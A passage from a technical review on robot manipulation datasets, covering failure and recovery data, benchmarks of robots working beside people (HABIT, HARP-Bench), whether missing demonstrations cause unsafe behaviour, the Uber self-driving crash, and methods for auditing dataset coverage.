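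Enough driving would in principle overcome Liu and Feng's curse of rarity, but $\rho$ is zero for recordings made in an empty room, however long they run. The more basic problem with most robot data is therefore that the relevant events are missing altogether, which developers can fix by changing who is in the room.

### The failure data that exists

RoboMIND, a dataset from Wu and colleagues, contains 107,000 successful episodes, about 30,000 of them simulated. It also includes 5,000 failures on real robots, kept from the episodes that inspectors rejected and each annotated with its cause. In one, a plate slips out of a rack because the arm missed the slot. In another, the gripper opens unexpectedly and drops a carrot, presumably because the operator triggered it by accident.

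These recordings could train a program to recognise failures, or serve as examples of what to avoid. They are less useful for imitation. The published examples are operators' mistakes, which may leave the robot in different states from the ones a policy reaches on its own. Episodes that end at the failure, such as one that ends with a carrot on the floor, also don't show how to recover.

*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan et al., 2025) generated failures together with their corrections. It started with successful simulated runs of picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. At one stage of each run, the software shifted or rotated the gripper's target, or froze the arm for a while. If the task then failed, the software matched positions on the failed path with positions on the correct one and computed the movement between them. It replayed the run with this correction and kept the failure and its correction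 only if the task now succeeded.

The result was 131,000 pairs of failures and recoveries, plus about 56,000 examples without a failure. One failed run can yield several pairs, so there are fewer independent failures than pairs.

Lin and colleagues used the data to train a vision-language model as an assistant. Every ten steps, the model checks recent images for a failure. If it detects one, it moves the arm itself before returning control to the VLA.

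| VLA | Success alone | Success with the assistant | Extra successes in 75 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% | 3 |
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% | 17 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% | 6 |

The gain for OpenVLA is substantial, while the gain for π0-FAST is three runs. With objects that the assistant hadn't seen, such as a sphere, OpenVLA-OFT improved by an average of 17.4 percentage points. But the VLAs themselves trained only on successful runs, so the experiment doesn't show what they would learn directly from failures. The method also corrects only the arm's movements, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet repair errors involving the object itself.

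Other collections follow the same idea. RoboFAC has 9,440 failed episodes from simulated and real robots, according to *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026), which describes a model trained partly on them. *LEAF* (2026) provides 3,303 simulated episodes, of which 2,260 failed, including some in which the robot corrected its mistake or succeeded on a later attempt. For *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), people took control of a simulated robot at the point of failure and had to work out how to recover without seeing how the original task had succeeded.

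All these failures happen to cubes, plates and carrots. None of the descriptions mentions a person whom the robot nearly hit.

### Why object failures are better recorded

Developers can produce manipulation failures whenever they like. *WorldGuide* (2026) lists several ways: move the objects, add noise to the robot's commands, or run a VLA that hasn't finished training. The half-trained models are especially useful because their failures look almost like successes until a grasp misses or the gripper opens too early. But running a half-trained model beside a person to see how it fails would be reckless.

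Object failures are also easy to label. WorldGuide used an automatic check of whether the task was complete, and a simulator always stores the cube's position. Near misses are harder to label because they require a judgement about something that didn't happen, such as whether the arm would have hit a person's hand if the person hadn't pulled it away. That judgement requires the positions and speeds of both the arm and the hand, and robot datasets seldom track the human body.

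Incentives probably matter as well. Developers compare policies by task success, so a policy's score falls when the robot drops a cup but not when it frightens a bystander. Near misses are common but often ignored in ordinary workplaces too, according to OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, even though each one is a chance to learn how to prevent accidents before anyone is hurt.

Using simulated people avoids the ethical problem of putting real people at risk. *HARP-Bench* (2026) describes 11,100 scripted demonstrations in which a robot works around an animated person. In ten of the tasks, the person interrupts the robot. The animated person can get in the way thousands of times, but only in ways that someone has programmed.

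Operator takeovers could provide real examples of near misses and the recoveries that followed. Once robots work around people, a supervising operator will sometimes take control because the arm is getting too close to somebody. Developers could save the recording of those few seconds and note why the operator stepped in.

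## Whether missing data causes unsafe behaviour

A dataset can lack near misses, wheelchair users and reaching hands without the resulting robot ever hurting anyone. An argument that leads from missing data to an injury needs four premises:

1. The situation occurs when the robot is in use.
2. The training data lacks a suitable response to it.
3. The policy doesn't acquire a suitable response from other training.
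4. The movement it makes instead harms someone, and nothing stops it in time.

The first two premises together establish only that there is a coverage gap. The third is about how far networks generalise, and whether the fourth is true depends on the robot arm, the person and whatever else protects that person. If any of these premises is false, the gap causes no harm.

Even when all four are true, the missing data may not be to blame, because a policy can respond badly to a situation that its data covers well. The harm that the gap causes is therefore a difference:

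$$\Delta=q\,(m_0-m_1)\,h$$

If the data lacks a suitable response to some situation, the expected number of extra injuries per task is $q(m_0 - m_1)h$. Here $q$ is the share of tasks in which the situation occurs, $m_0$ is the probability that the policy responds badly without a suitable response in the data, $m_1$ is the same probability with one, and $h$ is the chance that a bad response injures someone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody reaches across the counter in 1% of a kitchen robot's tasks, that $m_0$ is 60% and $m_1$ is 5%, and that 2% of bad responses cause an injury. The gap then causes 0.01 × 0.55 × 0.02 extra injuries per task, or about one in 9,000 tasks. A robot that did a hundred tasks a day would cause one extra injury roughly every three months.

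The experiments so far mostly measure $m_0$ and $m_1$ in staged situations. They provide little evidence about $q$, which is above zero in a family kitchen and close to zero inside a locked factory cage.

### The HABIT comparison

The best evidence comes from HABIT, which Song and colleagues released in June 2026. Its 60 tasks are split evenly between three roles for the human partner. A *collaborator* works with the robot on the same job, such as lifting objects off a shelf so that the robot can dust it. A *coworker* does a separate job in the same space, so the robot has to keep out of the way. A *supervisor* directs the robot's work by pointing.

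Song and colleagues chose two tasks per role for testing and fine-tuned two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, on each. A trial succeeded only if the robot completed every step, followed the partner's cues and timing, and avoided touching the partner or anything the partner was holding. The table gives the results of 20 trials per task for π0.5 after training on demonstrations with a partner.

| Task | Partner's role | What the robot has to do | Success |
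|---|---|---|---|
| Table Serving | Collaborator | Lift the dishes on whichever tray the partner approaches, so that a napkin can go underneath | 95% |
| Shelf Cleaning | Collaborator | Dust each shelf once the partner has lifted the objects off it | 45% |
| Waste Sorting | Coworker | Put cans in a bin while the partner clears bottles | 65% |
| Box Packaging | Coworker | Pack one box while the partner packs another | 85% |
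| Donut Serving | Supervisor | Put the donut that the partner points to on a tray | 95% |
| Food Storage | Supervisor | Put bread in the container that the partner points to | 70% |

The team also trained each model on robot-only demonstrations of the coworker and supervisor tasks. They left out the collaborator tasks because the robot can't do them alone. The operator, workspace and number of training steps were the same with and without a partner. Waste Sorting had 189 episodes (1.65 hours) with a partner and 202 (1.58 hours) without, so the robot-only policies were trained on about as much can-picking.

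Policies trained on data recorded without a partner collided with the partner far more often in both coworker tasks, whichever model was used. Recording with a partner also improved overall success most in these tasks. In Donut Serving, data recorded with and without a partner worked about equally well, because the instruction already identified the donut by its position and the pointing added no information.

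This pattern fits the argument because the advantage appears where the partner changes what the robot should do. If the recordings with a partner were simply better demonstrations, they should have helped in Donut Serving too, although at 95% there was little room for improvement.

However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the robot-only data includes neither visible people nor examples of the arm retreating. For a policy trained on that data, the test images are the first to include a person, and this unfamiliar input alone might disrupt its behaviour. A third set of recordings, with a partner who was visible but never in the way, would have separated this effect from that of the missing retreats.

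### Presence was not enough

The failed first version of Waste Sorting, in which the operators paused the arm instead of pulling it back, comes close to that missing condition. Unfamiliar images can't explain the collisions that followed, because both versions showed a person. The recorded response must be mostly responsible, unless something else changed between the two versions.

Copying a pause likely failed partly because a paused arm is still in the way. A person who keeps moving can run into it, and any contact counted as a collision. A pause may also be hard to copy exactly. Song and colleagues note that VLAs constantly produce small motions, so a policy that has learned to pause may creep forward when its gripper is already next to somebody's wrist. A retreat leaves space for such errors.

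### Ninety-two conflicts without a collision

To study yielding, Song and colleagues reviewed the videos of the coworker trials and marked every *conflict event*, a moment when the partner's arm entered the robot's workspace while the robot was acting. The π0.5 policies trained with a partner pulled back in all 43 events in Waste Sorting and all 49 in Box Packaging.

By the rule of three, 92 conflicts without a collision put the collision rate below about 3/92, or 3.3%, with 95% confidence. That is a good result for a research prototype, but at that upper limit, a robot that met twenty such conflicts a day could still hit someone every day and a half. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 conflicts without a collision, or about 13,000 trials at the rate conflicts occurred in these tests.

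Even the 3.3% limit is too low, because the events weren't independent. They came from 40 trials, and if the events within each trial are nearly identical, the limit rises to 7.5%. All 40 trials used the same partner, who also appeared in the policies' training data. With a sample of one person, the trials provide little evidence about how the robot behaves around people in general. The count also excludes events after the first failure in a trial, so it may miss how the robot yields after dropping a can.

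GR00T learned from the same demonstrations but did worse. It yielded in 89% of 47 events in Waste Sorting and 95% of 63 in Box Packaging, a total of eight collisions in 110 events. If the events were independent, a split as uneven as eight and zero would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. One possible reason is that the team kept GR00T's visual encoder frozen during fine-tuning, so it couldn't adapt to the new images. Whatever the reason, $m_1$ isn't zero and depends on the model as well as the data.

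The yielding also depends on how often the model receives new observations. π0.5 predicts ten steps at a time and GR00T sixteen, but the robot carried out only the first four before the model received a new observation. A robot that carried out all the predicted steps might have hit the partner more often with the same training.

### Different clothes, different bodies, a second person

Song and colleagues then varied the robot's human partner. In one set of trials, the usual partner wore colours missing from the training data. In another, two people with unfamiliar builds replaced the partner. Each average covers 120 trials, 20 for each of six tasks.

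| Condition | Successes in 120 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner and clothes | 91 | 75.8% |
| New clothing colours | 78 | 65.0% |
| New body shapes | 77 | 64.2% |

A rough 95% interval for the drop from one success rate, $p_1$, to another, $p_2$, is

$$(p_1-p_2)\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With $n$ = 120, the drop is 10.8 ± 11.5 percentage points for clothing and 11.7 ± 11.5 for body shape. The true drop for either change could be close to zero or more than 20 points.

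Most of the extra failures were manipulation errors such as missed grasps. The main exception was in the supervisor tasks, where the robot more often went to the wrong target when the person pointing had an unfamiliar build. Yielding stayed largely stable, which is reassuring about collisions. The manipulation errors are odd, because a shirt shouldn't affect how a robot picks up a can. If the drop in performance is real, the policy's movements seem to depend partly on irrelevant parts of the image.

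Faces seem to matter much less. Training π0.5 again with every face in the training videos blurred changed success on each task by at most one trial in 20. The policy apparently relies on arms and posture, at least for these tasks, so blurring faces for privacy may reduce performance less than one might expect.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in these trials. Three people took part: one was 162 cm and 57 kg, another 180 cm and 77 kg, and the third 170 cm and 120 kg. Their builds varied a fair amount for such a small group, but Song and colleagues don't describe any trials with children, wheelchair users, people on crutches, or people with a tremor or a missing limb. The partners also followed a fixed protocol, which for the coworker tasks set the order in which they picked things up, so the trials didn't test sudden, unplanned movements such as a visitor lunging for a falling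 glass.

Another trial put two people side by side at the waste-sorting table, although every training episode had only one. They took turns, but their movements sometimes overlapped. The policy had collisions in 2 of 46 conflict events, or 4.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 15%. The difference from none in 92 could easily be chance. But both collisions happened while the two people were moving at the same time, a pattern missing from the training data, which is consistent with a coverage gap.

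The overall success rate at that table was 65% with either one or two people, so anyone who looked only at task success would have missed the change.

### A simulated person who interferes

*HARP-Bench* tests the argument with animated people in 37 tasks, which fall under four conditions. In *cueing*, the person's behaviour shows what the robot should do. In *contribution*, the person does part of the job. In *interruption*, the person picks up or blocks something the robot needs. In *co-presence*, the person does unrelated work nearby.

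In an experiment similar to the HABIT comparison, researchers trained ACT, an imitation-learning model much smaller than a VLA, on 7,500 demonstrations either with or without a person. They then tested both versions in matching tasks.

| Test condition | Trained without a person | Trained with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody present | 42% | 41% |
| Contribution | 10% | 18% |
| Interruption | 5% | 8% |
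| Co-presence | 14% | 19% |
| Average with a person | 10% | 15% |

The improvement is consistent across the three conditions but small, and performance in the empty scene barely fell. Even after the gap was filled, the policy failed in 85% of the tests with a person. The researchers trained only one policy for each combination of task and kind of data, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary if they trained the policies again.

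The tests on a real arm covered one family of tasks, emptying a bin, and used policies trained only on simulated data. With a person doing part of the job, success rose from 0.13 (4 of 30 trials) to 0.33 (10 of 30) when the simulated demonstrations included a person. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight even if including a person made no difference. With a person interrupting, both policies failed all 30 of their trials. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 10%, but the demonstrations clearly didn't solve the problem. These tests measured only whether the bin got emptied, so they don't show whether the robot became any safer.

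The researchers did measure safety in simulation, over 100 episodes of each of the 37 tasks. For these tests, they trained all four learned policies on demonstrations that included a person. The two experts are scripted controllers that receive the position of every object, and only one also receives information about the person.

| Controller | Success | Episodes with a collision | Average closest distance |
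|---|---|---|---|
| Expert that tracks the person | 99% | 0% | 15.8 cm |
| Expert that ignores the person | 48% | 29.9% | 12.6 cm |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 9.5 cm |
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% | 13.3 cm |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 12.0 cm |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 10.4 cm |

There was no simple trade-off between task success and safety. The most successful learned policy, π0, hit the person in twice as many episodes as ACT did, but SmolVLA, a compact VLA, succeeded least of all and had the most collisions.

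These collision rates also fit poorly with the argument from missing data. The training set held 300 successful demonstrations of every task with the person present, and a run with a collision doesn't count as a success. The policies were therefore presumably trained on hundreds of collision-free examples of each task, yet they still made contact with the person in 10% to 21% of episodes. In the notation above, $m_1$ is large. Some of the collisions could be due to limited training or to the strangeness of simulated people. Still, the results show that a policy can fail to learn well enough from suitable demonstrations.

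The expert that ignores the person can grasp and plan well and lacks only information about the person. It still collided in 30% of episodes, so skill with objects alone doesn't keep people safe.

### When people in view make no difference

Some evidence suggests that missing data does not cause unsafe behaviour. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, Su, Meo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned VLAs to put food on a plate and to feed someone a marshmallow, using a standard rigid arm and a soft, bendable one. People moved freely in view of the cameras while the robots worked, which did not affect performance "as long as the workspace is not covered or interrupted". Su and colleagues conclude that VLAs are strongly robust to human presence.

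This result counts against the idea that a person in the background will generally disrupt a policy. It also helps explain the HABIT collisions. If an unfamiliar person in the image doesn't affect a VLA much, the robot-only policies probably hit people because they had never learned to give way.

*HARP-Bench* reports a similar finding. The expert that ignores the person succeeded without a collision in 97% of episodes in the co-presence tasks, where the person works nearby without taking part, but it almost never succeeded in the interruption tasks. A robot can therefore ignore people during long stretches of ordinary work and still usually succeed.

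But Su and colleagues attach the condition that nobody interrupts the workspace, which excludes the dangerous case of a hand in front of the gripper. Their test didn't measure how the arm responds when somebody reaches in, so it doesn't fully support their conclusion that VLAs will perform reliably in spaces shared with people. The main experiments also used only ten trials per condition. If the test with people in view also used ten, finding no problems would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

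The same experiments show how narrow learned behaviour can be. When the orange lay 10 centimetres outside the area covered by the demonstrations, the models failed every time. A policy this limited is unlikely to work out how to move around a person's elbow if no demonstration shows it.

### Could the policy learn it elsewhere?

The third premise is that none of a VLA's other training supplies the missing response. The HABIT comparison supports this to some extent. Its robot-only policies started from π0.5 and GR00T, which had both learned from large amounts of robot data, yet the policies still ran into people.

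Another possibility is that broad training taught π0.5 to avoid people, and fine-tuning on 200 episodes in an empty room then erased that behaviour. If so, robot-only data might remove safe behaviour as well as fail to teach it. Song and colleagues couldn't check this by testing the models before fine-tuning, because no public version supports their pair of arms.

Human video could also supply what the robot data lacks. Kareer and colleagues showed that, after broad enough pretraining, robots can learn new variations of a task from videos of people. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, reports a similar result for unfamiliar scenes. A policy trained on both human and robot data completed 40% of the steps in putting objects into containers, compared with 20% for one trained on robot data alone. The changes in these scenes included the colour, texture and position of objects.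 These results are good evidence that leaving an object out of the robot data need not cause problems, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of leaving out responses to people.

The closest thing to a test is the extra round of training on HABIT, in which π0.5 learned from 41 other tasks with a partner before it saw the target task. In Shelf Cleaning, a policy with this training reached 60% success after 100 demonstrations, while one without it never got past 45%, even with 200. Some of what the robot learned about working beside people evidently carries over to other tasks.

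However, the final demonstrations also included a partner. The decisive experiment would be to give a policy broad practice around people, teach it a new task from recordings made in an empty room, and test whether it still gave way to people. Song and colleagues leave this question to future work. If it did, developers could keep most of their robot-only data and add one good collection of encounters with people. A partial gap would then matter much less than the four premises suggest.

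One result suggests that the two kinds of data complement each other. The team trained π0.5 on both together and tested it in Waste Sorting and Food Storage, with and without a partner. This policy was the most successful in all four tests, although it received no more training steps than the others. When the policy that had learned Food Storage only with a partner was left alone with the bread, it waited for someone to point.

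### From a bad movement to an injury

That policy failed by standing still. The fourth premise requires a harmful movement, and a situation outside the data doesn't always produce one. Su and colleagues saw another harmless failure when they told their robots to feed someone a marshmallow but put an orange on the plate. The robots stopped partway through without picking up the orange. At other times, a policy continues with its task, and whether this is dangerous depends on what is in the way.

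None of these studies measures injuries. In the HABIT trials, brushing a sleeve, striking a wrist and touching a bottle in the partner's hand each count as one collision. A collision rate is therefore an upper limit on $h$ only for harm by contact, and it may be far above the true figure. It also doesn't count a hot pan that passes close to someone's face. *HARP-Bench* records when the robot comes within 10 centimetres of the person, but warns that this distance was chosen for the benchmark and isn't a safety standard.

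Whether a gap in the data makes a robot dangerous can depend heavily on the robot's body. The soft arm used by Su and colleagues weighs 5 kilograms and bends when something presses on it. During one trial, a person twice stopped it or pushed it aside for about five seconds, and each time it returned to its path and finished the task. This is convenient on a soft arm, because the person can push it away again. A heavy, rigid arm whose policy had the same gaps could trap the person against the table if it returned to its path in the same way.

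The last part of the premise, that nothing stops the movement, depends on protection outside the policy, such as an independent mechanism that halts the arm. With that protection, a gap in the data may cause a delay rather than an injury. But the policy still matters, because if it triggers the protective stop every few minutes, somebody will want to switch the stop off.

### The Uber crash

Experiments can show that a gap in the demonstration data makes bad movements more likely. Accident investigations could show whether such gaps have hurt anyone, but missing data is hard to separate from other causes, as a well-documented self-driving car crash illustrates.

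On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so it was then about 110 metres away and had plenty of room to stop.

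The software didn't recognise a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the positions it had recorded, so it couldn't detect that the object was crossing the road.

This looks like a typical coverage gap. People rarely push bicycles across dark roads, and a classifier trained on many such examples might have settled on the right label. All four premises could be true of this case.

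The investigators' findings point more directly to design decisions than to gaps in the data. The system made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's history whenever it gave the object a new label. Once the software predicted a collision, a rule delayed its response by one second to prevent needless braking. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to be the last protection, was looking at a phone. The board named this failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

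The case for a design failure is stronger than the case for missing data, although more data might also have helped. If the car had been trained on better images but followed the same rules, it might have labelled Herzberg correctly and still failed to predict that a pedestrian would cross there. A rule that kept the object's history could have allowed the car to detect that something was moving into its lane and brake, whatever the label, even with the same training images.

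Uber's car also differed from a VLA in that separate programs handled detection, prediction and braking, so investigators could read the sequence of labels and find the one-second delay. If a VLA struck someone, investigators would have its camera images and motor commands, but no labels or written rules connecting them. Either missing data or a poor design choice, such as running long action chunks without checking new camera images, could cause the same collision.

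Song and colleagues, Su and colleagues, and *HARP-Bench* base their case on experiments and cite no public investigation that traces an injury by a robot arm to demonstration data. They weren't studying accidents, so this is not evidence that no such injury has occurred.

To investigate whether missing data caused an injury, an investigator would first search the training data for the situation and check what the operators did in it. If a suitable response was missing, the investigator could train a second copy of the policy with that response added, and a third with the same number of extra episodes of ordinary work. The investigator would then give all three the images the robot recorded just before the injury. If only the second copy pulled back, missing data would be a plausible cause. If none of them did, adding the demonstrations wouldn't have been enough. All of this would be possible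 only if the manufacturer had kept the dataset, the training code and the robot's recordings.

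## How coverage can be audited

A *coverage audit* compares a dataset with the work the robot is meant to do, and lists the situations that the data lacks or shows without a suitable response. A developer can use one to check for many situations before the robot hurts anyone, whereas an investigator would search the training data for one particular situation after an injury.

### A robot in a dining room

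Suppose a company wants a robot arm to clear cups and plates from the tables of a care home while residents are still sitting there. It has 4,000 demonstrations. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The auditors start by describing the intended use: the tasks, the rooms, the arm's speed and load, and everyone who might come near it. This description has to come from the care home, not the dataset. By watching the dining room for a few days, the auditors might learn that residents often grab a cup just as someone clears it away, which an operator in a laboratory may never have thought of. Staff can add events too rare to turn up in a few days.

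Next, the auditors list the factors that could change what the arm should do. These might include a person's posture, mobility aid and activity, what the arm is carrying, and the light level. The auditors can leave out factors that wouldn't affect the arm's task, such as the colour of the tablecloth. Eight factors with four values each give 65,536 combinations of all eight but only 448 pairs of values, so counting pairs is realistic.

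Annotators then label the episodes, including the operator's response, and give each person in the footage a code number. Two annotators should label some of the same episodes independently, because their disagreements show which labels are vague. For example, "reaches into the workspace" probably needs a line on the table to mark where the workspace begins.

Software can do a first pass, but person detectors may miss the people the audit is meant to find. Suppose a detector finds wheelchair users in 190 episodes, and an annotator who checks 500 of the other 3,810 finds them in two more. The detector has probably missed about 15 episodes, though the true number could be as high as 55, so it would be worth checking the rest by hand.

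The table lists how many episodes show each pairing of person and behaviour together with a suitable response from the arm. The remaining episodes show no people.

| Person near the arm | Keeps still | Passes by | Reaches in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 900 | 640 | 210 | 1,750 |
| In an ordinary chair | 700 | – | 95 | 795 |
| In a wheelchair | 160 | 45 | 0 | 205 |
| Using a walking frame | 60 | 38 | 4 | 102 |
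| Total | 1,820 | 723 | 309 | 2,852 |

Every total passes a threshold of 30 episodes, including those for wheelchair users and reaching hands, but no episode shows a wheelchair user reaching in. The code numbers matter here too, because all 205 wheelchair episodes might show the same employee in a borrowed chair.

Suppose similar tables for the other factors reveal two more gaps, one involving hot drinks and one involving dim light. The auditors can't fill every gap at once, so they score each one. They estimate how often the situation occurs and how severe the outcome could be, then stage it 20 times with the current policy, using mannequins where a real person would be at risk. The score is frequency times severity times the share of tests in which the arm responded badly.

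| Gap | Suitable episodes | Times per 1,000 tasks | Severity (1–10) | Frequency × severity | Bad responses in 20 tests | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone passes by in dim light | 12 | 20 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheelchair user reaches in | 0 | 6 | 5 | 30 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Someone reaches in while the arm carries a hot drink | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 2 | 2.7 |
| Person with a walking frame reaches in | 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 10 | 8 |

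The tests completely change the order of urgency. Dim light looked like the most urgent gap before them, but the policy seems to have learned to handle it from other data. If the company has time to record 200 episodes, it could record about 120 with wheelchair users and 80 with people who use walking frames. It should recruit several people for each group and keep some of them out of the training data for later tests.

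The hot drink needs more tests before anyone decides what to do about it. Two bad responses in 20 tests are compatible with a true rate of around 30%, which would raise its score to about 8. Whatever the rate, putting a lid on the cup might be a better fix than collecting more data.

Severity scores are judgements, so the auditors should check whether other plausible values would change the decision. The walking frame, for example, would stay in second place even if its severity were raised to 10. Multiplication can also give a rare catastrophe a low score. An event that happens once in 100,000 tasks can score at most 0.1 on this scale, even if it could kill someone. A sensible extra rule is to test every potentially fatal gap, whatever its score.

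After retraining, the company repeats the tests, including some that the old policy passed, because new demonstrations can make other behaviour worse. The audit still covers only the factors that somebody listed. Auditors can roughly estimate how much the list leaves out with the Good–Turing method, which uses the number of behaviours that appear only once in the footage.

### Measuring variety automatically

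Several automatic measures need no labels or list of factors. The *Vendi score* expresses a dataset's variety as an effective number of different episodes. Software gives every pair of episodes a similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common, and arranges these numbers in a square table $K$ with a row and a column for each of the $n$ episodes. The score is

$$V=\exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\right)$$

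where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which add up to 1. If the episodes form groups that are identical inside and have nothing in common with one another, the non-zero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares of the dataset. A thousand copies of one episode score 1, and a thousand completely different episodes score 1,000.

Suppose 1,000 recordings show the arm clearing eight kinds of tableware equally often, and none includes a wheelchair user. The score is 8. If the team instead spreads its recordings evenly over sixteen kinds, the score doubles to 16, even though the recordings still include no wheelchair users.

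The score can rise more for the less useful addition. Spreading the original 1,000 recordings over nine kinds of tableware raises it from 8 to 9. Replacing ten of them with recordings of a wheelchair user reaching in raises it only to about 8.3, because ten recordings out of 1,000 have little effect on the total.

Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity You Can Actually Measure*, apply the same calculation to whole robot demonstrations. At each moment, they combine the image features, the robot's state and its action into one point, so an episode becomes a path through a high-dimensional space. They summarise the shape of that path as a list of numbers, called a *signature*, and treat two episodes as similar if their signatures are similar. They call the method model-free because it needs no trained policy or trial runs.

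One study used a measure of variety to pick subsets of demonstrations. In three of four tasks on a real arm, a policy trained on the chosen subset did better than one trained on all the demonstrations. In simulated tasks, correlations between variety and success ranged from 0.74 to 1.00. However, the subsets also differed in size, and a larger subset would tend to raise both variety and success.

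The measure depends heavily on how similarity is defined. When Sirigiri and colleagues replaced signatures with another established way of comparing sequences, the chosen subsets were no better than random ones. They recorded one task under five lighting conditions, and the measure didn't distinguish between them. They suspect that the image features don't capture overall brightness. The features might also fail to capture a walking frame at the edge of the picture.

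Signatures also do not capture speed or pauses, which is a serious limitation for a safety audit. An arm that backs away from someone slowly traces the same path as one that does so quickly, and a pause does not change the arm's own path.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation*, compare datasets with an outside reference instead. They took 8,000 pictures from OpenImages, a large and varied photograph collection. For each picture, they found the most similar opening frame in a dataset, and they averaged these best similarities:

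$$S=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\ \max_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\ \cos\big(f(q),f(d)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of reference pictures, $\mathcal{D}$ now stands for the dataset's opening frames, and $f$ turns a picture into a list of features. Just 10,000 episodes from the paper's own dataset of everyday videos of human hands scored higher than DROID, AgiBot World or a widely used part of Open X-Embodiment.

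This measure can reveal that a dataset looks nothing like the outside world, which comparing episodes with one another can't. But it only considers the first frame of each episode, so it misses anyone who walks in later and everything the robot does. OpenImages is also a poor reference for a care home. The auditors of the dining-room robot could instead use photographs of the dining room as the reference and look at the ones with the worst matches, because an average would hide a few unmatched photographs of people in wheelchairs.

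Other measures work while people are still collecting demonstrations. In *EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a person demonstrates tasks with a hand-held gripper while wearing a headset. Before each recording, the headset displays three scores from 0 to 100 for how much the wrist view, head view and wrist position differ from those in earlier recordings. Twice a second, the software finds the most similar stored examples and converts the similarity into a percentile, so the person can move an object or change position until the scores rise.

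With 200 demonstrations of sorting peppers, this guidance raised a robot's success from 2 of 20 trials to 10 of 20 and added only about four seconds to each recording. However, the scores measure how much a demonstration differs from the data already collected, not how relevant it is to the robot's future work. A person recording alone in a kitchen can keep getting high scores just by rearranging the peppers.

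Xu and colleagues also reject episodes in which the wrist or head moves implausibly fast. This is a sensible check for tracking faults, but it might also remove the moment when someone snatches the gripper away from a child.

### Two audits of robot data

*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru et al., 2026) counted the instructions in five datasets used to train or test VLAs. For comparison, it included ALFRED and SCOUT, two robotics datasets that focus more on language.

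| Dataset | Instructions counted | Distinct instructions | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 (0.02%) | 49 |
| BridgeData | 864,000 | 11,693 (1.4%) | 1,189 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 (0.2%) | 74 |
| Language Table | 7 million | 127,370 (1.8%) | 928 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 (1.7%) | 79 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 (79.9%) | 2,627 |
| SCOUT | 23,000 | 8,795 (39.4%) | 1,631 |

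The percentages probably exaggerate the repetition. BridgeData can't contain 864,000 separate demonstrations, because even its larger successor has only 60,100. The count seems to include each episode's instruction once per time step. The share of distinct instructions in BridgeData would be at least 19% if measured per episode.

The small vocabularies are harder to dismiss. RT-1's 49 words include "jalapeno" and "redbull" but not "stop", "wait", "not" or any word for a person. Across the datasets, fewer than 2% of instructions contained a negation or a condition. People use both in safety instructions, such as "don't carry that over the baby" or "if she reaches for it, let go". A VLA's backbone has learned these words from the web, but the robot data contains almost no examples of how they should change a movement. Wanna and colleagues didn't test whether this makes policies ignore such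 instructions.

*Auditing Instruction—Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) looks for a different fault, a good movement paired with the wrong instruction. For example, an episode might show the arm picking up a bottle while its label says to place the bottle in a box. Checks for jerky or failed movements would miss this mismatch.

Their method treats each camera, and the record of the robot's own movements, as a separate witness. For every episode, each source estimates the probability of each possible task, based on the labels of the 30 most similar episodes and on the average episode for each task. The method then combines the estimates and gives more weight to confident ones:

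$$r=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log C}$$

A source's weight $r$ depends on the entropy $H$ of its estimate $p$ and the number of possible tasks $C$. With two tasks, a blocked camera that gives each a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0, while a camera that gives them 90% and 10% gets 0.53. If the combined estimate disagrees with the episode's label, the method flags the episode and suggests a new label.

The team deliberately mislabelled 30% of the episodes in two real-robot datasets. In one of them, the method found 99.2% of the wrong labels, and nearly 98% of its suggested corrections were right. In the other, they trained policies on the data before and after cleaning:

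| Treatment of the flagged episodes | Success in 80 trials | Success at placing objects (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 73.8% | 50% |
| Removed | 78.8% | 40% |
| Relabelled | 90.0% | 65% |

Removing the flagged episodes produced only four extra successes in 80 trials, which could be due to chance. Relabelling them worked better, presumably because their movements were still worth learning from.

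The errors were artificial, and the method needs a fixed list of tasks with several examples of each. That requirement is a particular concern for rare situations. If an operator pulls the arm back from someone's hand in a single episode, the most similar episodes may belong to another task, and the method could flag a good demonstration. An automatic cleaning step might then delete the only recording of a near miss. Holk and colleagues didn't test this, but a person should look at the unusual episodes before anyone removes them.

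### Counting the people

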